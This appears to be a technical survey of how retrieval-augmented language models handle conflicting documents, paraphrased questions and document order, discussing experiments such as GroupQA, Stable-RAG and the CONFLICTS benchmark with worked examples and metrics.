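# Robustness of retrieval-augmented language models to conflicting documents and paraphrased questions

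## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what robustness means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Without documents, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. That knowledge goes out of date, and a reader cannot trace where a claim came from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method under this name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They pointed out that an operator can update such a system by replacing its documents, and that a reader can inspect what it looked up. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues list the search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as commercial examples in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025).

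The answer depends on what the documents state and how the user words the question, and the operator does not fully control either. Web pages contradict one another. Two people looking for the same fact word their questions differently, and one of them may get a worse answer. Robustness means answering well despite conflicting documents and differences in wording.

### From question to answer

A RAG system draws on a collection of documents, usually split into short passages. Lewis and colleagues split the December 2018 version of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A question (the query) first goes to the retriever, which ranks the passages by relevance and passes on the top k. Many experiments set k to 5.

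Sparse retrievers match words. The usual one, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrievers compare learned vectors. In the design of Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, one neural network, E_P, turns each passage p into a list of 768 numbers. Another, E_Q, does the same for the question q, and the score is the dot product of the two lists:

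sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The system computes the passage vectors in advance, so only the question needs encoding when it arrives. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage with the answer calls him a villain, so a retriever that matches words has trouble finding it, while a dense retriever can give the two expressions similar vectors.

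On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever put a passage with the answer among the first 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%. They suspect this is because the SQuAD questions come from a narrow choice of articles, and because annotators wrote them with the passage in view and so repeated its words. If the second explanation is right, a retriever's measured performance can depend on how closely the question's wording matches the document's.

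Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved documents. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) describes a chain of rerankers, each of which passes on a list no longer than the one it received. In the pipeline of *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a language model tuned for ranking reorders the k retrieved passages and passes on a smaller number, k'. The retriever and the reranker both select for relevance, which differs from truth or usefulness. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) gives this as a main reason answers still fail when the needed evidence is among the top k.

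The surviving text becomes the context, which the system places before the generator together with the question. The generator is the language model that writes the answer. Its instructions may allow for abstention, that is, declining to answer when the evidence or the confidence is insufficient. In the original design of Lewis and colleagues the generator read the documents separately. For a question x, a document z and an answer y, one of their two versions computed

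p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the top k documents. Each document thus voted for an answer with a weight set by its relevance. The standard pipeline today puts all k documents into one context, so contradictory statements stand side by side and the generator has to sort them out.

Retrieving more passages does not always improve answers. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) ran 500 SQuAD questions through a small pipeline under many settings. When the number of passages rose from three to five, the retriever found the right source paragraph for 83.4% of questions on average, up from 77.8%, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single independent author and an old, small generator that cut its input off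 at 512 tokens (word pieces), and this truncation may account for part of the drop.

### One question and five documents

Take an invented question, "Who is the director of the Aldmere Museum?", and suppose that five documents in the collection mention the museum.

| Document | Date | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Museum website | 2026 | Ruth Amado is the director of the Aldmere Museum. |
| Local newspaper | 2026 | Aldmere Museum director Ruth Amado opened the new wing. |
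| Press release | 2024 | The trustees name Ruth Amado director of the Aldmere Museum. |
| Travel guide | 2021 | Peter Lind runs the Aldmere Museum. |
| Café page | 2026 | The Aldmere Museum runs a café by the river. |

With k = 5, the retriever returns all of them. The café page is a noise document, meaning that it does not help answer the question, and a reranker might well drop it. The reranker would probably keep the travel guide, which answers the question directly but is old. The generator therefore receives two names. A good answer is Ruth Amado, perhaps with a note that Lind held the post earlier.

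In this example, the majority of the documents happen to be right. If ten websites had copied the travel guide, a generator that chose the answer found in the most documents would name Lind. The dates are therefore a better reason for choosing Amado than the number of pages that mention her.

### Conflict between documents and conflict with memory

The travel guide and the museum's website conflict because they support answers that a system cannot give together without qualifying them. Answers that differ only in detail do not conflict. For example, Cattan and colleagues treat "Wednesday 10th April 1912" and "April 1912" as the same answer to when the Titanic set sail. They also do not count a page as conflicting if it is on the right subject but does not answer the question, such as one about the ship anchoring in Queenstown a day later.

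Retrieved documents can also conflict with the generator's parametric knowledge. If its training ended in 2022, for example, it may have learned that Peter Lind is the museum's director, which the outdated guide supports and the museum's own website contradicts. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common cause of such conflicts. Both kinds of conflict can affect the same answer. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, cite earlier findings that RAG systems sometimes fall back on parametric knowledge to break a tie between documents. The generator can still use its parametric knowledge even when the documents don't conflict. On Natural Questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, whether from memory or from partial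 clues in the text.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists another kind of conflict, within the model's own memory, which appears when the model gives different answers to paraphrases of the same question. This can happen without any documents, so the generator already has some sensitivity to wording before a retriever is added.

Documents usually conflict for one of four reasons:

- Ambiguity: Wang and colleagues use the birth year of Michael Jordan, which is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and a good answer gives both with their owners.
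- Age: the number of known exoplanets keeps rising, so pages from different years report different totals and the newest should prevail.
- Honest disagreement: studies of a treatment can reach opposite results, and a system should then describe the dispute without taking a side.
- Error: a misinformation document, one on the right subject that supports a false answer, should have no influence on the answer at all.

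Cattan and colleagues turn distinctions of this sort into a taxonomy with five categories.

### What robustness asks for

For a question q, the retriever returns documents D, and the generator then writes an answer f(q, D). A paraphrase q' keeps the meaning and correct answer of q, and retrieves documents D'. A robust system gives an f(q', D') that conveys the same answer as f(q, D), though the wording may differ, as in "Ruth Amado" and "The director is Ruth Amado". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, had already described this idea for models without retrieval, as behaviour that stays the same when the input changes but its meaning does not.

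This requirement applies only to true paraphrases. Query perturbation is the broader term for any change to the wording, including typing errors and added words. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) take a question about when the Cannes film festival takes place and rewrite it in a formal tone, misspell "take" as "takr", and ask when the festival "might" be held. The last version is deliberately vaguer, so a slightly different answer to it would not be a serious error.

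A robust system should give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, but when documents contradict each other, the right answer depends on the cause of the contradiction. If someone adds a page with a made-up director to the museum's five documents, the answer should stay the same. If the new page is a reliable announcement that Amado has handed over to a successor, the answer should change. If two towns each have an Aldmere Museum, the answer should cover both. A system that always returned "Ruth Amado" would be wrong in the last two cases.

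### Two routes from wording to answer

Rewording a question can change the answer by changing which documents the retriever returns and how the generator reads them. In the museum example, suppose a crude retriever ranks documents by how many content words they share with the question and returns the top three (k = 3). For "Who is the director of the Aldmere Museum?" it returns the website, the newspaper and the press release, which all contain "director". For "Who runs the Aldmere Museum?" the travel guide and the café page move to the top because they contain "runs", leaving room for only one document that names Amado. The generator now has one page supporting Lind and one supporting Amado.

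The new wording could change the answer even if all five documents were in the context both times. "Peter Lind runs the Aldmere Museum" repeats the second question almost word for word, and a generator may favour the sentence whose wording is closest to the question.

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, drew a causal diagram of how a question's wording affects the model's answer. The wording affects the answer both directly and through the retrieved text. An ideal retriever would remove the effect through the retrieved text, since it would return the same text for every wording of the same fact.

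Experimenters can separate the routes by keeping the documents fixed. Comparing f(q, D) with f(q', D) isolates the effect of rewording on the generator, and comparing f(q', D) with f(q', D') shows the added effect of changing the documents. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) isolates the generator by giving every paraphrase the original question's documents. Perçin and colleagues run the generator without documents (closed-book), then with only correct documents (oracle), and finally in the full pipeline. They find that the route with the larger effect varies with the dataset and the kind of rewording.

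### Measuring the answers

Exact match (EM) is the share of answers that equal an accepted answer after normalisation, which in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) means ignoring punctuation and articles. *SQuAD* also reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the words of the answer. If the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system writes "monsoon trough", EM is 0. Both of the system's words are right, so precision is 2/2. They cover two of the four words left in the accepted answer after "the" is ignored, so recall is 2/4. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

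Unlike EM, F1 gives partial credit to answers that are shorter or longer than the correct one, and sometimes to false answers. In one question from Cattan and colleagues, the correct answer is April 4, 2017, but one source gives May 30, 2017. The wrong date shares one of its three words with the correct date, so its F1 is 0.33.

F1 over a list of answers suits questions with several right answers. A system that gives 1963, 1956 and a false 1998 as birth years for people named Michael Jordan has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. Some papers define EM more strictly. Perçin and colleagues use a looser measure, Match, which only checks whether the output contains the accepted answer. For answers of a paragraph or longer, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

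The common measure for a retriever is Recall@k, the share of relevant documents found among the first k results. If the three pages that name Amado count as relevant, Recall@3 is 3/3 for the question with "director" and 1/3 for the one with "runs". Karpukhin and colleagues instead use top-k accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the k retrieved passages contains the answer. Both wordings succeed by that measure, so it does not show the shift towards the outdated guide.

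Consistency is how much the answers to equivalent inputs agree, whether or not they are correct. A simple measure is the share of all paraphrase pairs that get the same answer. Five paraphrases make ten pairs. Three hypothetical systems, each asked about the museum's director in five ways, would score as follows.

| System | Answers to the five paraphrases | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
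| Steady and right | Amado five times | 100% | 100% |
| Wavering | Amado four times, Lind once | 80% | 60% |
| Steady and wrong | Lind five times | 0% | 100% |

The wavering system fails four of its ten pairs, each because of one wrong answer. The system that always names Lind is perfectly consistent but never right, and judged on consistency alone it would rank above a system that is right four times out of five.

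*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares accuracy with the share of consistent answers across paraphrased benchmark questions. The correlation is 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, where the less accurate models tend to be more consistent. When answers are long, a system can also be accurate without being consistent, since it can give a different valid answer to each paraphrase.

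Average accuracy can also hide instability. Suppose a model gets only the first of two questions right with one wording, and only the second right with another. Its accuracy is 50% both times, although both answers have changed between right and wrong. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, find a milder form of this in 13 models without retrieval. Paraphrasing usually changes the models' overall accuracy little but flips many individual answers.

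A stricter score counts a question as solved only if the system answers every wording of it correctly. Hagström and colleagues report this score for Atlas, a small retrieval-augmented model. Atlas answered 80% of questions correctly in their original wording and had a pairwise consistency of 74%, but it answered every wording correctly for only 42% of questions.

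## What makes a model side with one group of documents: the GroupQA experiments

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which features of a text lead a model to agree with it when retrieved documents contradict one another. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs yes/no questions such as "is aspartame linked to cancer" with real web pages on both sides. GPT-4 wrote the questions. The researchers searched Google for an affirmative and a negative version of each question, and kept a page only if two language models gave its position the same label. From each page they took the 512-token passage most relevant to the question. The version for testing LLaMA-2 Chat has 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

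The model under test read one paragraph for yes and one for no, then answered. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the answer matches its position. For a paragraph p_yes that supports yes,

WR(p_yes, q) = average over all p_no of 1[f(p_yes, p_no, q) = yes]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Every pairing ran in both orders, and every paragraph faced at least five opposing ones.

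In every model except GPT-4, paragraphs that a dense retriever rated as more similar to the question had higher win rates. Readability and vocabulary size made no difference. When Wan and colleagues edited paragraphs to include the line "The following text is about the question:", followed by the question, the win rate rose substantially. Stylistic changes, such as adding scientific references, had no effect or lowered it. Relevance already determines which documents reach the generator, and in these models it also influenced which of those documents the answer followed.

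The models date from 2023 and were given only two paragraphs at a time. A real search may return five pages on one side and three on the other, with several repeating each other.

### Building groups of documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built the GroupQA dataset to study such groups. GPT-4o generated 1,948 yes/no questions on 95 subjects, for example "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?". A template turned each question into a positive and a negative assertion, and a Google search supplied the top ten pages for each. Two language models labeled each page by the side it supported, and a manual check of 100 documents confirmed 99% of their labels. An embedding model then picked the most relevant paragraph from each page.

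Naphade discarded 313 questions that had documents on only one side. That left 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question, split almost evenly between yes and no. The questions are contested and have no reference answer, so the experiments measure what changes a model's answer, not whether it is correct.

The main tests used DeepSeek-R1-8B, Gemini-2.5-FL, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B. Naphade first recorded the probability that a model answers yes to a question q without documents, P(yes | q), which he calls the prior. He then recorded the probability when the model is also given a set of documents D, P(yes | q, D). To vary the number and diversity of documents, he added ones that all opposed the prior answer, either different pages or rewordings of one page. To vary their order, he kept the same documents and swapped their positions.

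### Model size

Naphade measures how far documents move a model with a quantity he calls plasticity:

PL = (1/n) · Σ |P(yes | q_i, D_i) − P(yes | q_i)|

He reports 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, a tenfold difference. Across ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, tested on 100 questions, plasticity fell with size roughly as 0.180 · x^(−0.097), where x is the number of parameters in billions. He concludes that larger models take up less evidence from documents.

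The evidence for this is weak. The curve accounts for less than half of the variation between models (R² = 0.472), and it falls only from 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to 0.12 at 70 billion. That last value is sixteen times the 0.0074 reported for Llama-3.1-70B. The smaller figure may come from a different calculation. The model's average probability of yes was 0.681 without documents and 0.688 with them, a difference of 0.007, but comparing averages lets rises and falls cancel out, which the formula avoids by taking absolute values. The share of answers that flipped doesn't consistently fall with size either. Over the whole dataset, it was 12.1% for Llama-3.1-70B and 10.4% for Qwen3-32B, which is less than half as large.

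### Repeating one document

The most direct evidence concerns repetition. For each of 200 questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten documents that opposed its prior answer. The documents were distinct web pages in one condition and paraphrases of a single page in the other.

| Model | Answers flipped, distinct pages | Answers flipped, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct pages | Documents needed, paraphrases |
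|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns give the average number of documents needed to flip an answer, counting only answers that flipped. Paraphrases flipped more answers in all four models but needed more documents to do it. With one or two documents, distinct pages had the stronger effect on Llama-3.1-70B, but paraphrases overtook them as the context grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly.

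The size of the effect is uncertain, since Qwen3-32B's gap of 6.4 points amounts to about 13 questions out of 200. The design may also be imbalanced. GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side on average, so most questions lack ten distinct opposing pages, whereas any number of paraphrases can be generated. Some of the advantage may come from the number of paraphrases.

Repetition flipped answers less often when the context already contained one document for each side. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct pages kept more of their influence than paraphrases did, but in some of the smaller models paraphrases still had more influence. Asking a model to reason step by step moved its probabilities by less than half a percentage point, but Naphade's prompt placed the reasoning after the answer. Reasoning before the answer might have a larger effect.

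A later experiment found that repeating a document gave almost no benefit when no other document contradicted it. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested four models on 1,900 questions about invented events, which the models could almost never answer without documents. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% correctly with one suitable document, 72.1% with five copies of that document and 71.6% with five paraphrases of it. With five documents of different genres, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, it answered 87.8% correctly. The other three models gained 11 to 24 percentage points from the mixed set.

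Here the models had no prior answer to give up and no contradiction to settle, so the result is compatible with Naphade's. Repetition seems to influence which side a model takes in a disagreement, but does little to help it extract a fact. Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity of genre, and it persisted when they removed documents that stated the answer word for word. A mixed set is also more likely to include a document that the model can use easily, which may contribute to the gain. The models answered 80% of questions correctly from an encyclopedia entry alone but only 53% from a social media post alone.

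### Predicting the group from its members

Naphade also claims that comparisons of single documents or pairs cannot predict the effects of a group. He did not test this directly, which would require predicting a group's effect from the measured effects of its members and checking the prediction. The crossover between distinct pages and paraphrases does support the claim, since a test with one or two documents would suggest that distinct pages are more influential, which is wrong for larger groups.

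A model's own account of which documents influence its answer is no substitute for such a test. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model picked the right document on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing among nine documents. Similarly, Wan and colleagues had earlier asked models to rate how convincing individual paragraphs were, and found that the ratings bore little relation to the paragraphs' win rates.

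### When to follow the majority

Whether a model should follow the larger group depends on how the documents came to agree. Suppose that three web pages name Peter Lind as director of the Aldmere Museum and two name Ruth Amado. Assume that one of them is the director, that both are equally likely before anyone reads the pages, and that each page is right with a probability of 70%. If all five authors found out independently, the odds are

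Lind : Amado = (0.7³ × 0.3²) : (0.3³ × 0.7²) = 0.7 : 0.3

and following the majority is reasonable, because Lind is the director with a probability of 70%. Now suppose that the three pages naming Lind all copied one travel guide. They are right or wrong together, so they count as a single source:

Lind : Amado = (0.7 × 0.3²) : (0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.3 : 0.7

The probability that Lind is the director drops to 30%, although the generator sees the same five pages. Reliability also matters. If a page that is right 95% of the time contradicts two independent pages that are each right 70% of the time, its answer has a 78% probability of being correct. Counting pages also works poorly when several answers are valid, because the web may cover them unevenly, as the documents in Wang and colleagues' RAMDocs dataset do.

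By this calculation, paraphrases of one document should add nothing. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models separate agreement between sources from repeated text. They gave 13 models tables about fictional people, products and places, in which two sources disagreed on one detail, and had the models choose between the two values. They measured how far naming the sources shifted the probability of an answer:

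SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

With one table on each side, most models favoured a government agency over a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

- Two identical tables from two different users shifted the preference by 33.9 points on average.
- One table that named both users as its sources shifted it by 6.2 points.
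- The same table from the same user, shown twice, shifted it by 30.0 points.

Repeating text therefore had nearly as much effect without a second source as with one, and adding a second source without repeating text had little effect. In the first and third arrangements, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. This is nearly the opposite of what models should do according to the museum calculation.

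Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues had more success with training. They made a copy of Gemma-3-4B and trained it to give the original model's probabilities for the context without repetition, even when one table appeared twice:

L = 0.2 · KL(original, no repetition ‖ copy, no repetition) + 0.8 · KL(original, no repetition ‖ copy, repetition)

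KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition. When an unsourced table conflicted with a government one, using this loss together with a prompt to consider credibility cut the effect of repeating the unsourced table from 45.9 to 9.6 points. It also weakened the model's original preference for the government source by about a quarter.

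An operator could delete duplicates before generation, which would work for identical tables, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Schuster and colleagues also warn against deleting duplicates without regard to their source. Two pages with the same content may be independent confirmation, as the museum example shows.

### The order of the documents

Naphade's fourth finding is that models give the most weight to the documents presented first. He gave the models one document supporting their prior answer and one opposing it, then swapped their order. All four models were more likely to keep the prior answer when the supporting document came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5%. This effect is small, and a test with two documents cannot show how influence is spread across ten.

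Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, found much greater sensitivity to order with five passages. They kept the passage containing the answer (the gold document) in a fixed position and reordered the other four. On 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, they recorded how often reordering led Llama-3-8B to a wrong answer. The rate was 50.8% with the gold document first and 84.4% with it last. This appears to be a worst-case measure, which counts a question if even one order produces a wrong answer. Still, it shows that the order of the other passages can affect the answer even when the gold document comes first.

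Their training method, Stable-RAG, aims to make the answer independent of the order:

1. Run the model on all 5! = 120 orders of the five passages. For each, record the hidden state of the last layer just before the answer begins, which is the list of numbers from which the model produces its first word.
2. Group the hidden states by spectral clustering, with exp(−(1 − cos(h_i, h_j))/σ) as the similarity of states h_i and h_j. The constant σ sets how sharply similarity falls as the states diverge.
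3. Generate an answer only from the state nearest the centre of each cluster, so that a few answers stand in for all 120.
4. Build pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. If some orders lead to the right answer and others do not, the most frequent right answer is preferred to the most frequent wrong one. If every order fails, the preferred answer is the correct one where the passages contain it, and "I don't know" where they do not. Questions that the model answers correctly in every order are left out.
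5. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises the average of

−log sigmoid(β · [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

Here x is the question with its passages in one particular order, π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

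After training, the rate of wrong answers under reordering fell to 28.3% when the gold document came first and to 73.0% when it came last. Average accuracy over three datasets and two retrievers rose from 45.7% to 52.3% for Llama-3-8B, and from 48.1% to 50.3% for Qwen3-8B. An answer counted as correct if it contained the accepted answer.

Some of the gain in accuracy comes from preference training in general. In one setting on Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B scored 40.8% before training, 44.8% after ordinary DPO and 48.1% after Stable-RAG. Stable-RAG's order-based pairs improved on ordinary DPO in five of six settings and did slightly worse in the sixth. On sensitivity to order, Stable-RAG barely improved on Pos2Distill, an earlier method against positional bias, which had rates of 29.5% and 73.2%. Reordering the documents could still spoil many answers after training.

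### Three measures of retrieval robustness

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, reported a more reassuring result under ordinary conditions. They drew 1,500 questions from three datasets, retrieved Wikipedia passages with BM25 and with a dense retriever, and tested 11 models on 5 to 100 passages. They presented the passages in the retriever's order, reversed and shuffled.

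Let f(q, k, o) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly with k passages in order o, and 0 if it does not. Without passages, the score is f(q, 0). The benchmark defines three measures:

- No-degradation rate (NDR) is the average of 1[f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)] over all questions, sizes and orders. It falls when retrieval spoils an answer that the model gets right from memory.
- Retrieval size robustness (RSR) is the average of 1[f(q, k_i, o) ≥ f(q, k_j, o) for every smaller size k_j], taken over all sizes k_i except the smallest. It falls when adding passages turns a right answer into a wrong one.
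- Retrieval order robustness (ROR) is the average of 1 − 2 · sd[f(q, k, o)] over all questions and sizes, where sd is the standard deviation across the orders.

If a model answers correctly in two orders and wrongly in the third, the standard deviation is 0.47 and the ROR for that case is 0.06. An overall ROR of 90% therefore means that changing the order changed whether the answer was correct in roughly one case out of ten. As with consistency, a model that is always wrong would score 100% on all three measures.

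All 11 models scored above 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. These scores are compatible with the high failure rates in *Stable-RAG* because Cao and colleagues averaged results over three orders per set of passages, while Zhang and colleagues searched many more orders for one that fails. A model can score well on average even if many questions have an order that makes it fail.

The remaining failures still reduced accuracy. On about 14% of questions, Mistral Large answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it, and its overall accuracy was lower with retrieval. Larger models often had a lower NDR than smaller ones because they answer more questions correctly from memory, so retrieval can turn more correct answers into wrong ones. When Cao and colleagues added the model's own draft answer to the prompt, robustness improved, but the best accuracy achievable with retrieval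 tended to fall.

Only GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the top-ranked passage first. The other models did better with the order reversed, which puts that passage next to the question at the end of the prompt. The advantage Naphade found for the first document is therefore not a general rule for arranging passages. Choosing the best of the three orders for each question would have raised accuracy well above that of any fixed order, so the best order varies by question.

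## What a good answer looks like when sources disagree: the CONFLICTS benchmark

The GroupQA experiments measured which side a model takes when documents disagree, but not whether it should take a side. Cattan and colleagues address that question with CONFLICTS, a benchmark Google Research released in June 2025. Each query comes with real search results and a label for the type of conflict among them. For each of the five types, they also define an expected behaviour, which is how a good response should treat the disagreement.

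### Five types of conflict

| Type | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Where do peaches come from? Several pages name China, and one praises the peaches of a Californian farm. | Answer directly, without raising doubts or alternatives. |
| Complementary information | What does CI mean in the police? It can mean confidential informant or circle inspector. | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate. |
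| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? Some pages recommend it and another advises against it. | Describe the dispute and summarise each side neutrally. |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the most recent answer, with older ones optional. |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives 4 April 2017 and another 30 May 2017. | Give the right date and ignore the false one. |

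The main test for whether answers are complementary is whether one person could reasonably accept them all at once. For example, a search for "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" returns some pages that support yes and others that support no, but both answers can be right because it depends on the city.

If nobody could accept all the answers, the cause of the conflict determines its type. In the museum example, the conflict comes from an old travel guide, so its type is outdated information. The misinformation type covers honest mistakes as well as deception. Another page gives 30 May as the day the *Prison Break* season ended, so the false date may be a mix-up.

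### 458 labelled searches

Cattan and colleagues took their queries from existing datasets. They took 162 from Wan and colleagues' ConflictingQA, along with its web pages. They also used 146 questions from SituatedQA whose answers depend on time or place, 95 questions from FreshQA about fast-changing facts, and 55 unambiguous questions from QACC. For the questions from these last three datasets, they retrieved the top ten Google results. Each query in the benchmark has 9.2 results on average.

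Google's short snippets often leave out the context that explains a disagreement. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", they give dates such as 1933, 1937 and 1955, which refer to different events but seem contradictory without the full articles. The researchers therefore also extracted from each page the 512-token passage most relevant to the query.

Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each query independently and settled their differences by discussion, and a third reviewed the result. For the three types with a single correct answer (no conflict, outdated information and misinformation), the annotators also recorded that answer. They could choose "other" if no type fitted, but never did. The researchers dropped 18 queries without relevant results, so abstention is never the expected response in CONFLICTS.

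The final set has 161 queries with no conflict, 115 with complementary information, 115 with conflicting opinions, 62 with outdated information and 5 with misinformation. These proportions reflect how the queries were chosen, so they do not show how common each type is in ordinary searches.

CONFLICTS has only five cases of misinformation, too few to measure reliably how well a system handles them. If a system handled four of them well, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 28% to 99%. In their results by type, Cattan and colleagues combine these cases with outdated information, which makes up almost the whole group. They suspect that misinformation is rare in the set because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. CONFLICTS therefore provides little evidence about systems that search less carefully filtered collections, or about pages planted to mislead.

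Later researchers have tried to fill this gap. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a 736-query benchmark with the same five types, including 37 cases of misinformation and 128 queries that a system should refuse to answer. Other datasets use artificial conflicts. RAMDocs adds false documents, and *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a set of 500 questions into which GPT-4o inserted conflicts. A manual check of 100 questions confirmed 91% of the insertions, but the paper treats the set as supplementary because artificial conflicts may leave traces that real ones lack.

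### Naming the type

In the first task, a model reads the query, the search results, and a definition and example of each conflict type, then chooses the type that fits. Qwen 2.5 72B chose correctly for 53.1% of queries, Gemma 3 27B for 53.9%, GPT-4o for 59.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash for 60.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 65.3%. Always choosing "no conflict" would have been correct for 35%.

In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with the original prompt and newer models. On 406 of the queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7%. On all 458 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.7% in their rerun, compared with the published 65.3%. They suggest that Google may have changed the hosted model and that their input format may have differed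 from the original. In either case, small differences between the published scores are weak evidence of a difference in performance.

They also tested 11 decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. These scored between 50.0% and 67.0%, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions at 66.3%. Ten of them matched or exceeded Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those that were not free cost at most a quarter as much. An operator could use a decision model for most queries and send only the quarter of queries with the least confident answers to Gemini 3.8 Flash. For eight of the 11 models, this combination statistically tied with using Gemini 3.8 Flash for every query and cost 25% to 37% as much, though a test this size could miss a loss of a few points.

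Some of the remaining errors may come from unclear boundaries between the types. Two people reviewed each example in Mishra and colleagues' training set, which includes queries from CONFLICTS, and they agreed on the type in 83% of cases, compared with 95% on the new benchmark. Models would still have to improve to reach even the lower figure.

Khatri and colleagues also removed every publication date, which did not significantly change any model's accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 69.1% of the outdated conflicts with dates and 67.3% without them. The researchers conclude that models recognise old pages from their content, such as the words "former" and "as of". The museum's travel guide would give them no such clue, since it states in the present tense that Lind runs the museum.

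A larger test of misinformation used 96 queries without a conflict, with the correct answer in one search result replaced by a plausible wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets as misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the originals. For GPT-6 Luna Decisions, the figures were only 24.0% and 1.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported some type of conflict in 71.9% of the altered sets, so it sometimes detected a conflict but misidentified the cause. A generator that followed the wrong label might present the false answer as a second opinion.

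### From the type to the response

The second task is to write a response with citations. Cattan and colleagues compared four prompts:

- The plain prompt contains only the query, the search results and the instruction to answer from them.
- With the two-step prompt, the model first predicts the type, then answers with a description of that type in the prompt.
- With the one-step prompt, the model reads the definitions of all five types, then names one and answers in the same output.
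- The true-type prompt describes the type that the annotators chose.

An LLM judge decided whether each response followed the expected behaviour. The table gives the percentage that did.

| Model | Plain | Two-step | One-step | True type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 |
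| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 |
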